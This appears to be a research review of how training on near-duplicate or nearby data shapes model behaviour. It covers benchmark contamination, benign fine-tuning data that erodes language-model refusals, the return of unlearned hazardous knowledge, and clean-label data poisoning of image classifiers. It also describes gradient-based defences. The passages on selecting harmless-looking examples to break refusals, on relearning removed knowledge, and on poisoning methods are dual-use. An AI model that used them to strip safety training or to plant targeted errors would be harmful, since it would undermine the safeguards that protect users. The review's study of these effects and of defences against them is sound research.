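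On ZebraLogic, by contrast, only training on exact copies clearly improved accuracy. Training on paraphrases left accuracy within about two points of its starting level, and training on puzzles that combined all three changes lowered it by almost nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that replacing the categories also changed the reasoning in Claude's solutions, and that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the test.

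On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied tasks, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves by 7 to 9 points. These gains are not much larger than the noise, since the model's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points before fine-tuning. Semantic duplicates produced their largest gain on the related benchmark, HumanEval, which is the opposite of what shallow generalisation would produce. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this to the richness of the rewritten data. Their prompt also told Claude to put an explanatory comment above every line of code, so the model may have learned to explain its steps as it writes, which would help with any programming task.

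### Duplicates among ordinary training data

A developer's data would contain duplicates scattered among other examples. To imitate this, Spiesberger and colleagues ran the MuSR experiment described at the start, in which the 10,000 training examples include 500 duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen questions. They took this rate from their search for MBPP duplicates. Of 100 texts drawn at random from the 0.1 per cent of the data closest to each task, an average of 40 were duplicates of that task, which implies 4 duplicates per task in every 10,000 texts.

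They trained three base models for ten passes over the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each training set.

| Model and half of MuSR | Before training | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
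| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Models trained on semantic duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on the seen half than models trained on ordinary data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half. All six differences are statistically significant. However, part of Olmo 3's gap on the unseen half arose because the copy trained on ordinary data got worse late in training. After five passes, Olmo 3 had shown no clear gain from the duplicates on either half. In an earlier version of the experiment, Qwen3 also showed no gain on unseen questions, scoring 52.0 per cent with duplicates and 53.6 per cent with ordinary data.

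Training on exact copies did not help Olmo 3 on the unseen half, but training on semantic duplicates seemed to. Greater variety may be the reason, since the set of semantic duplicates has 500 different stories, while the set of exact copies has 125 stories repeated four times each. The difference between the two sets is not statistically significant for Olmo 3 or Qwen3 after ten passes, and Qwen3.5 did equally well with either set.

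The 5 per cent figure is doubtful as a natural rate because it comes from beginners' programming tasks, which appear all over the internet. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and for CodeForces they mention only a few per problem. They also put the number for each MBPP task at "tens to one hundred" across all the data. Out of 350 million texts, that would be less than a thousandth of the rate of 4 in 10,000, unless the number includes only the pairs that the judge examined.

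The effect of duplicates also depends on when the model sees them. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* reports that a model can forget even test questions it saw 144 times if training continues on enough other data. The amount needed is more than five times the Chinchilla recommendation of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The MuSR duplicates were present until the end of fine-tuning, so they probably had more effect than the same number would have early in a base model's training.

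### Close items that are not duplicates

To test whether similarity of subject alone could explain the gains, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on the training texts with the highest cosine similarity to the test questions, excluding duplicates.

| Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Close non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 65.3 to 68.6, depending on the source of the texts |
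| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 22.9 |

The changes on MuSR and MBPP are within the margin of error, but the fall on ZebraLogic is far outside it. Training on texts whose embeddings are close to those of test questions therefore does not always raise the score on those questions, and can lower it.

The MuSR result is a weak test of this point, because the control texts, though the closest available, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. In the search for programming duplicates, pairs below about 0.35 were almost never duplicates, while 60 to 85 per cent of those above 0.8 were. Olmo 3's data seems to contain no problems like MuSR's, according to *soft contamination*, a web version of the study on co-author Gavin Leech's site.

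A stricter control would use new murder mysteries from the MuSR generator, each built from its own tree of facts, so that they share the target's format and method but not its solution. The test on the unseen half is close to this, since the model trained only on versions of other mysteries and still gained at least 20 points. Examples that are not duplicates of a question can therefore help a great deal with it, although the control texts, which were at best on similar subjects, did not have this effect.

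Most of the close texts for ZebraLogic were logic puzzles far simpler than those in the test. Training on them may have taught the model to give short solutions that fail on larger puzzles, although the experiment doesn't test this. As in the two-weight model with the wrong label, training on a neighbour can strongly affect the model's answer to a target and still make that answer worse.

### What else could explain the gains

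Guessing solves about half of MuSR's two-suspect mysteries. The three base models started at 50 to 56 per cent, so part of their later gain may come from learning to follow a long story and name a suspect in the expected form. Ordinary training examples teach a model to answer questions, but not this type of question. Learning the format is a less likely explanation for Olmo 3 Instruct's gain, because that model started at 66 per cent.

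A model could also learn how the generator builds its stories. The trees contain facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, and suspicious facts that may mislead the reader. A model that learns which combination identifies the murderer can solve new stories from the same generator without getting better at other mysteries. This would explain the equal gains on both halves.

The worked solutions probably contributed too. Olmo 3 reached 81 to 83 per cent on MuSR when trained on solutions written by GPT-4.1 mini, and 86 to 87 per cent when trained on those by Claude Opus 4.5. The two teachers themselves scored 84.0 and 91.6 per cent respectively. The fine-tuned model came close to its teacher each time, which suggests that it was learning the teacher's way of solving these puzzles. Training the model on the same teacher's solutions to unrelated problems could separate this effect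 from that of the questions.

Earlier exposure makes the results on ZebraLogic and MBPP, but not MuSR, hard to interpret. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on word-for-word copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles, so the "unseen" half was not really unseen, and the model had less to learn from further copies. MBPP has the same problem because every task had a duplicate in the original training data.

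The evidence that the gains are shallow is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Olmo 3 scored about 28 per cent on True Detective, not far above guessing, and a model that mostly guesses has little ability for further training to build on. The standard error was more than 3 points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which have little in common with ZebraLogic's puzzles. HumanEval is the only closely related benchmark on which the model was doing reasonably well, and its score rose. Five other general benchmarks changed little after training on MuSR duplicates, which at least rules out a broad improvement in ability.

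### Contamination or learning?

Yang and colleagues left a related question open in 2023, using two problems from GSM-8K as an example. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. Both ask for the sum of the other two people's present ages. The answers are 50 and 47, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the other problem, but the steps are the same. Diane's problem fits Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate, yet GSM-8K's creators published it as training data.

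Researchers routinely train a model on one part of a dataset, test it on another, and count any improvement as learning. The gain on the unseen half of MuSR is learning in this sense. It becomes misleading when someone treats the score as a measure of general reasoning, or compares the model with one that wasn't trained on part of MuSR.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) make a similar distinction in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They say that, unlike training on the test itself, using knowledge of a test's tasks during training is not malpractice, but it does distort comparisons between models. Newer models seem to get higher MMLU scores than older ones from the same amount of computing power, but this difference disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data before testing them.

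Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection that shallow generalisation may be good enough. If developers can cover every common task in training, users may not care whether a model could handle an unfamiliar one. They accept covering common tasks as a valid aim, but say developers should state it openly, because practice on known tasks may not prepare a model for new ones. They also argue that benchmark gains mix real improvement with the effect of more training data that resembles the tests, and warn against reading their results as proof that AI progress is an illusion.

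Changing the content of a test question can help distinguish a memorised answer from a learned method. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on paraphrases of questions from RealWorldQA, a benchmark about photographs. The model scored 87 per cent on the original questions but 57 per cent on versions with altered content. Memorisation also explains the gains that *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports for small models trained from scratch on data containing exact copies of a mathematics test.

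Changing only the wording of a question is a less reliable check for contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer the original correctly but fail the paraphrase, which looks like contamination. In many other cases they fail the original but answer the paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original cannot explain.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead treat improvement after rewriting as the warning sign. They had copies of a model rewrite 100 test questions, leaving out some information and adding noise, and then had the model answer from one or more rewrites at once. Many models did better this way than with a full restatement of the question, and Song and colleagues infer that the incomplete rewrites had helped the models recall the test. But a model that had never trained on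 the test could also improve, because several rewrites together can restore what each leaves out, and the copies may do some of the reasoning as they rewrite.

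## Neighbours of harmful or forgotten material in language models

Training on a reworded test question teaches a model how to solve the original. Training on neighbours can also undo earlier training. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and use unlearning to stop models from producing particular knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken both the refusals and the unlearning, even when the text contains none of the unlearned answers.

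### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

Early work on fine-tuning had shown that a safety-trained model answers harmful requests more often after training on ordinary, harmless instructions. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) asked whether some harmless examples increase harmful answers more than others. They used Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially gave no fully harmful answers to their 520 harmful test requests. They took the harmless examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of instructions with answers, after using a keyword filter to remove harmful content and refusals.

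They ranked these examples by resemblance to a few harmful requests with harmful answers. One ranking used the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the examples. The other used gradient similarity to the harmful answers, and ranked an example lower if its gradient resembled those of refusals to the same requests.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the 100 top-ranked examples or on 100 random ones. The table gives the percentage of test requests that received a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-3.5 and averaged over five runs.

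| Fine-tuning data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 closest to harmful examples by embedding | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| 100 closest by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| The whole collection, for one pass | 34.6 | 44.8 |

This is close to the four-model experiment described at the start. For Alpaca, the indirect influence of the neighbours is 58 points by embedding and about 54 by gradient. The results for Dolly are less certain because the gradient figure had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs.

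Another group, trained on 100 openly harmful examples, gave harmful answers to 65.8 per cent of the requests. The group trained on the harmless examples closest by embedding did so slightly more often. The two groups were level on a simpler measure, with about 95 per cent of answers containing no refusal phrase.

The examples chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also made other models more likely to give harmful answers. After training on the Alpaca examples closest by embedding, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 57.0 per cent of requests, compared with 25.9 per cent after training on random examples. For Google's Gemma 7B, the figures were 49.3 and 34.2 per cent.

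A second group, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), reproduced the main result in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They applied the gradient method to the same model and tested it on 330 different requests, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.52 for examples selected from Alpaca and 3.40 for those from Dolly, compared with 1.13 and 1.21 for random examples.

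### Lists and arithmetic

The selected examples had little to do with harm. Of the 100 Alpaca examples closest by gradient to harmful reference examples about illegal activities, 45 asked for a list. When the reference examples were hate speech, 32 of the closest 100 were mathematics or unit conversions.

He and colleagues therefore tested these formats directly, without using either ranking. After training on 100 randomly chosen list questions from Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 39.4 per cent of requests. Training on 100 mathematics questions led to 56.3 per cent. Rewriting only the answers in 100 random examples as lists raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 per cent, so the change of layout alone produced most of the effect seen with the rankings.

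A likely reason is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to start with "1." is less likely to start with an apology, and once it starts answering, it tends to continue. Guan and colleagues found more evidence for this when they trained a model on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens. The model became much more harmful, although its answers were too short to be of much use.

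The gradient and embedding measures can also disagree on arithmetic problems. Training on 100 random problems from GSM-8K raised the rate of harmful answers to 41.0 per cent. The 100 problems closest to harmful examples by gradient raised it to 53.4 per cent and the 100 farthest to 19.4 per cent, with similar gains in arithmetic. Ranking by embedding gave the opposite result, with the closest 100 leading to a rate of 18.3 per cent and the farthest 100 to 47.3 per cent.

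### Outlying examples

Guan and colleagues also found damaging examples by looking for outliers, meaning harmless examples that are unusual for the model. This required no comparison with harmful text. To find the outliers, they estimated each example's self-influence as the dot product of its gradient with itself. The highest scores went mostly to very short answers, so they adjusted the score for length.

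After training on 100 of the adjusted outliers, the model had an average harm score of 3.47 for Alpaca and 3.71 for Dolly, about the same as the 3.52 and 3.40 for He and colleagues' selection. Guan and colleagues suggest that safety training keeps a model within a range of familiar, safe answers, and that unusual examples push it out of that range whether or not they are harmful.

At first sight this contradicts the idea that nearness to harm matters. But the two methods measure different parts of the same quantity. To first order, the effect of a step on a neighbour *n* on the loss of a harmful target *t* depends on the dot product of their gradients, which can be written as

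∇ℓ(*t*) · ∇ℓ(*n*) = ‖∇ℓ(*t*)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(*n*)‖ × cos(∇ℓ(*t*), ∇ℓ(*n*))

He et al. rescaled the gradients to equal length, so their ranking uses only the cosine. The self-influence estimate, ‖∇ℓ(*n*)‖², depends only on the gradient's length. An example can therefore have a large effect because its gradient points towards harmful answers, or because it is long and points only slightly that way.

He and colleagues report that the average cosine with harmful examples is only 0.05 for list examples, 0.01 for GSM-8K and about −0.04 for random examples. At values this low, differences in gradient length could easily matter as much as differences in direction. But length alone cannot explain the damage, because a long gradient pointing away from harmful answers should make them less likely. The outliers probably also share a direction, plausibly one that pushes the model away from the usual opening words.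 Comparing the cosines of outliers that weaken refusals with those of outliers that don't would test this.

### Is nearness to harm the cause?

He and colleagues found that similarity to harmful examples is not enough to predict the damage. Their ranking failed when they compared each example's gradient only with those of harmful examples and left out the refusals.

| Gradient ranking | Alpaca: closest 100 | Alpaca: farthest 100 | Dolly: closest 100 | Dolly: farthest 100 |
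|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers only | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| Similarity to harmful answers minus similarity to refusals | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

The examples that the first ranking placed farthest from harm did as much damage as the closest ones, or far more. He and colleagues suspect that other factors interfere with the comparison. One may be how much a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have in common, including the request itself. Subtracting one similarity from the other removes much of this overlap and leaves the difference between complying and refusing. If so, an example is dangerous because it pushes the model from refusing towards complying, and closeness to harmful text is only a rough sign of that.

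In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the rate of harmful answers rose from nearly zero to as much as 85.7 per cent. The damage was similar whether they chose the examples at random or for the strongest or weakest conflict with the gradients of safety training. They conclude that such conflict is sufficient but not necessary to break refusals.

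This is hard to reconcile with the 3.8 per cent in the table above, from the 100 Alpaca examples ranked as safest. The experiments differ in their models, safety training and test requests. The strength of the fine-tuning may also matter, because He and colleagues found that smaller batches tended to do more damage. If training is strong enough for any 100 examples to break refusals, choosing the examples will make little difference. Selection would then have its clearest effect under gentler training, where random examples leave most refusals intact.

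Several other explanations for the loss of safety remain open. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists safety training that affects only the first tokens or a small share of the parameters, models' tendency to revert to what they learned before safety training, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the loss depends on the task and not on similarity. That is a fair objection to predictions based on the subject of the data, but it applies less to gradient similarity, which can be high for a list of recipes and a harmful answer on different subjects.

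*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines harmless requests that a model at first refuses, and when learning to answer them carries over to harmful requests. The harmless requests are neighbours of the harmful ones in the sense that the model already responds to both in the same way.

### Filtering by effect instead of content

If a developer can use gradients to identify the examples that weaken refusals, they can remove those examples before training. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Gradient* for Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for turning a base model into an assistant. To reduce the computation, they compressed the gradients and used only the last four blocks of the network. Processing the whole collection took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

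In one study, researchers removed the 20 per cent of training examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. They then tested the models with GCG, an attack that adds an automatically optimised string to a harmful request. The attack's success rate fell by up to 22 per cent compared with training on all the examples. The filter worked better than the method of He and colleagues, and better than a language model that judged each example by its content. The models' general, coding, mathematical and medical abilities mostly stayed about the same or improved. The removed examples included arithmetic told as a story, plain coding tasks and failed attempts to use software tools, most of which a content filter would have no reason to flag.

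The same gradient measure also linked examples that look nothing alike. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which is called emergent misalignment. Reddy and colleagues compared 6,000 insecure programs with 6,000 similar secure ones. A random insecure program was closer by gradient to the model's harmful answers than a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would be 50 per cent. Both figures come from models that were already misaligned, so they do not show that the link could have been detected in advance.

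In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave out the harmful examples altogether. Their score estimates how much a training step on an example would reduce the model's preference for a refusal-like opening over a compliant one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 "identity-shift" examples, which contain nothing openly harmful but weaken refusals.

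| Defence | Harmful answers after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
| Llama Guard, a content filter | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 29 |
| Adding safety examples to the training data | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 |

Calculating the score takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. Its success supports the view that the effect on the opening words is closer to the cause than resemblance to harmful text is. But the identity-shift examples were a distinct group the experimenters added on purpose. Finding the most damaging examples within an ordinary collection such as Alpaca is harder, and closer to the problem Reddy and colleagues tackled.

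### Refusals that survive inside the model

Fine-tuning on harmless examples seems to override refusals more than it erases them. Guo and colleagues checked at each layer whether the model's internal activity at the start of an answer favoured refusing or complying. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew stronger through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher.

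A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. A fixed refusal-style opening also cut the rate of harmful answers by 50 per cent without changing the parameters. The opening gives the model no new information about which requests are harmful, so the model must still have been able to recognise at least some of them.

The harmful answers had not disappeared during safety training either. A list of party ideas cannot teach a model how to commit a crime, so the model must have learned the harmful content earlier, and safety training had stopped it from using that content. Unlearning is supposed to go further and leave the model as if it had never learned the content.

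### Unlearned knowledge that returns

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on harmless, related text brings back unlearned knowledge, an effect they call benign relearning. They kept answers to the test questions out of the fine-tuning text. Some earlier experiments had included them, so the models could simply have learned the answers again.

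One of their tests used TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. They unlearned 200 questions and answers about ten of these authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model, and then fine-tuned it on some of the same material with one book per author left out. In one case, the fine-tuning text mentioned only the book *Promise by the Seine*. When asked for the author's other famous books, the unlearned model had answered "Tensor Law", but after fine-tuning it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*. After light unlearning, the model recovered the missing titles more than 70 per cent of the time. Recovery was less likely with heavier unlearning or with more than 40 steps of fine-tuning.

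Another test used WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security. GPT-4 rated the answers of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the average to between 1.00 and 1.67, and fine-tuning on general background text without the answers then raised it back to between 5.08 and 5.20. The unlearning in these runs was done with LoRA, and Hu and colleagues found this kind of unlearning easier to reverse than unlearning that changes all the parameters.

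In an artificial experiment, Hu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on one half of an unlearned association can bring back the other half. They trained Llama 2 7B to memorise lists of common first names in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" in several places. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it no longer produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on the parts of the lists that ended at "Anthony". "Mark" never followed "Anthony" in this text. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the pair returned, by how often it had appeared in the original lists.

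| Length of the fine-tuning | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 steps | 0 | 1 | 17 | 48 |
| 17 steps | 0 | 23 | 97 | 100 |

Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the connection between them. As the model became more likely to produce "Anthony" again, it also became more likely to produce "Mark" after it. Connections that were stronger before unlearning returned more easily.

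### Recovery and overlap

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with less closely related text. English lists ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back for every prompt, and lists of English women's names did so for 20 per cent of prompts. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought it back for 9 per cent, the same as gibberish, so the name was not enough without the familiar context. Since even gibberish had a small effect, some of the recovery does not depend on resemblance.

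Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) used BLUR, a benchmark that supplies fine-tuning text at three levels of relevance to the unlearned material, for a broader comparison. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text was about the character, the next about wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was Lorem Ipsum, a mock Latin placeholder text. None of the text contained answers to the test questions. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the original model's answer reappears. GA (gradient ascent), NPO (negative preference optimisation) and SCRUB are unlearning methods.

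| Unlearned material and method | After unlearning | High relevance | Middle relevance | Lorem Ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, GA | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Hazardous knowledge, GA | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
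| Famous people, GA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Famous people, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

In eight of the nine rows, more relevant text led to more recovery. In the exception, text about car brands brought back slightly more about famous people than text about films and celebrities did. In the other two rows for famous people, the car text brought back nearly as much as the film and celebrity text, which is hard to explain by overlap in subject.

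Part of the recovery may be a return to fluent English. Unlearning with GA or NPO left the model's answers about hazardous knowledge badly garbled. Their perplexity, which measures how unlikely they are under the original model, was above 200, compared with 1.5 for the original model's own answers. Training on any fluent text could repair some of that damage, and a fluent answer shares more words with the original answer even if it is wrong. Lorem Ipsum cannot provide this repair, so comparing it with the other texts doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of fluency. The Harry Potter results under GA and NPO are better evidence for the effect of relevance, because the answers had stayed fluent and the most relevant text still recovered far more than the general text about magic.

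Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared relevance and quantity together. They made 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, covering scientific abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned the model on the unlearned data itself, on retained data from the same field, or on unrelated data. The table gives accuracy on the unlearned data, which was 78.9% before unlearning and 0.0% after.

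| Amount of fine-tuning data, relative to the unlearned data | Unlearned data | Retained data | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the unlearned data led to more recovery than fine-tuning on six times as much retained data. Retained data led to a little more recovery than unrelated data. However, the unlearning had damaged the whole model. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same unlearning procedure cut accuracy on retained data from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent and arithmetic scores to zero. Much of the recovery in the last two columns is therefore probably general repair of the model.

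Xu, Yue and colleagues cite evidence that overlap in sentence structure can matter more than overlap in subject. They note that erased concepts also return in image models.

### Supplying knowledge or reactivating it

Training on neighbours can bring back an unlearned answer for two reasons. The neighbours may supply the missing information, either directly or by giving the model enough to work it out. The unlearning may then have worked perfectly, since a model that had never seen the target would learn the same thing from the neighbours. Alternatively, the model may still contain the information and training on the neighbours reactivates it, which means the unlearning only suppressed the target.

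An experimenter can tell these apart by comparing the unlearned model with a model retrained without the target. The experimenter fine-tunes both models on the same neighbours, then tests them on the target. Suppose the original model answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the results are as follows.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, if the neighbours supply the answer | After, if they reactivate it |
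|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the target | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Unlearned | 5% | 60% | 60% |

The unlearned model improves by 55 points in both cases, so its improvement alone doesn't show whether it had kept anything about the target. In the middle column, the retrained model ends up equally good, so there is no sign that the unlearned model had kept anything. In the last column, training on the neighbours doesn't improve the retrained model, so the final 40-point gap between the two models must come from something that unlearning left behind. The other 15 points only bring the unlearned model back to the level of a model that never saw the target.

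Real results could fall in between. If the retrained model ended at 35 per cent and the unlearned one at 60, the 25-point gap would estimate the reactivated part. Fine-tuning both models on unrelated text as well would show whether reactivation requires training on neighbours or happens with any further training.

Researchers rarely run this comparison for large language models. Hu, Kale and colleagues call retraining the gold standard but note that it is expensive and that the original training data is not accessible. Still, the likely result is fairly clear for a few of the experiments.

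The invented authors are the strongest case for reactivation. Nobody can work out the title *Le Petit Sultan* from the title *Promise by the Seine*, so a retrained model would almost never produce it. An experimenter could easily check this by repeating the fine-tuning without the facts about the authors, because the model learned those facts in fine-tuning. In the experiment with first names, the first column of results is a rough substitute for this check. There, the pair had appeared only once and the relearning text never brought it back, so that text does not supply the name "Mark" by itself.

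The Harry Potter results are harder to interpret. In one test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on material about the books and then unlearned it. After further training on passages that never mention Hermione Granger, the model produced her name again. But Llama 2's original training data almost certainly included text about her, so a version never fine-tuned on the book material would probably name her too. Judging whether the model had forgotten her would require comparing it with a model trained without any text about Harry Potter, which is impractical to make.

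For hazardous knowledge, both explanations are plausible. The text contained no direct answers, but background knowledge can help a model reason its way to an answer, and it would also help a retrained model. GPT-4 also rates answers partly on their relevance to the question, so a model that only recovers its fluency scores higher.

When the neighbours are close enough, the obvious explanation is that the model learns the answer from them, rather than regaining access to knowledge it already had. Llama 2 learned to solve Janet's question from a rewording, and would have done so whether or not it had unlearned the original. A model can also learn the answers afresh when it is fine-tuned on the unlearned data itself. In some of Xu, Yue and colleagues' runs, this fine-tuning raised accuracy to 83.8 per cent, above the 78.9 per cent the model had scored before unlearning. Reactivating old knowledge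 would not be expected to take a model past its starting point, so the fine-tuning had probably taught it something more.

Unrelated data, by contrast, cannot supply the content of particular abstracts, so the rise from 0.0 to 65.7 per cent must come from repair, reactivation or both. A model can predict much of a scientific abstract it has never seen, and only a model retrained without these abstracts would show how much.

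Comparison with a retrained model is also needed when knowledge fails to return. Using an unlearning method that changes only the most influential parameters, Xu, Yue and colleagues reduced accuracy on the unlearned data from 78.9 to 37.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on retained data raised it only to 46.9 per cent. After a stronger version of the method, fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it from 27.8 to 31.5 per cent. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is justified because they did not try to reverse it with any of the unlearned data, although a tenth of that data had been enough in their main experiments. Accuracy on retained data had also dropped by 10 to 14 points. If a model retrained without the unlearned data would score 60 per cent on it, then unlearning has damaged the model stuck at 46.9 per cent as well as making it forget.

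## Neighbours in image models

Training a language model on lists, such as lists of party ideas, changed how it answered requests for help with a crime, though the two look unrelated to a reader. Image models allow a more direct test of the difference between looking alike and being close inside a network. Researchers can change a photograph's internal features while barely changing its appearance, then measure how training on it affects a different picture.

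### A dog photograph that changes the answer on a fish

Most layers of an image classifier turn the pixels into a list of features, and the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of those features. Developers often take the earlier layers, called the feature extractor, from a network that someone else has trained. They freeze the extractor and train only the last layer on their own pictures.

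The last layer is then a linear model like the two-weight one, but its inputs are features from the extractor. The kernel between two pictures is the dot product of their feature lists, so the pixels affect it only through the features they produce. In the two-weight model, a neighbour with the label −1 and a similarity of 0.8 brought the target's output to −0.8, and a similarity of 0.99 would have brought it to −0.99. Training on a dog photograph with almost the same features as a fish photograph should therefore change the model's answer on the fish almost as much as training on the fish itself with the label "dog".

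*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* showed in 2018 that adding one altered picture to the training data can make a model misclassify a chosen test picture. The altered picture still looked like an ordinary dog or fish, but its features lay close to those of the test picture, which came from the other class. The method is called clean-label poisoning because the altered picture keeps its correct label. The experimenters trained the last layer of a network called InceptionV3 on 900 dogs, 900 fish and the one altered picture. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the model put the target in the wrong class every time, with a median confidence of 99.6 per cent. Overall test accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5 per cent.

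This perfect record depended on the last layer having more weights (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), which let it fit every picture exactly, including the altered one. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach on CIFAR-10, where a last layer with about 5,000 weights has to fit 50,000 pictures. They altered 500 of the pictures in each trial and ran 20 trials at each of three limits on how far a pixel could change. The table gives the share of trials in which the model put the target in the intended wrong class, without any attempt to filter the data.

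| How the altered pictures relate to the target | What the developer trains | Smallest changes | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features close to the target's | Last layer only | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Features surrounding the target's | Last layer only | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradients that push the target towards the wrong class | Whole network, from scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

The first two rows differ because the last layer can separate the altered pictures from the target when they all lie slightly to one side of it, but not when they surround it. A linear layer's score for the average of several feature lists is the average of their scores, so if every surrounding picture scores higher for "dog" than for "fish", a target at their centre must too. In the two-weight model, neighbours on both sides of the target likewise fixed its output.

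### When every layer trains

A single altered picture had much less effect in *Poison Frogs!* when all the layers of the network could change. The experimenters continued training a small network, already trained on CIFAR-10, with one altered frog whose features matched those of an airplane. The network learned to classify the frog correctly and still classified the airplane as an airplane. The boundary in the last layer hardly moved, whereas in the earlier experiment it had turned by an average of 23 degrees to include the altered picture. The early layers changed instead, so that the frog's features again resembled those of other frogs.

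The kernel explains the difference. When every layer trains, the gradient also includes the early layers' parameters, and that part depends on the pixels and on activity at every stage. The frog and the airplane matched only at the end of the network, so training could correct the prediction for the frog through the early layers without also changing the one for the airplane.

The experimenters overcame this by using about 50 altered pictures and blending a faint copy of the target into each, at up to 30 per cent opacity. This made it harder for the network to separate the pictures from the target, and about 60 per cent of attempts to make it mistake a bird for a dog succeeded. These pictures are a less clear case of indirect influence, because they put about 50 faint copies of the target into the training data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that the effect of feature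 collisions gradually fades if the developer retrains the network on new clean data.

Training the whole network does not always protect the target, however. The last row of Han and colleagues' results comes from gradient matching, which chooses the altered pictures using gradients instead of features. The first-order formula for the target's loss holds whichever layers are trained, so these pictures can still push the target towards a wrong label.

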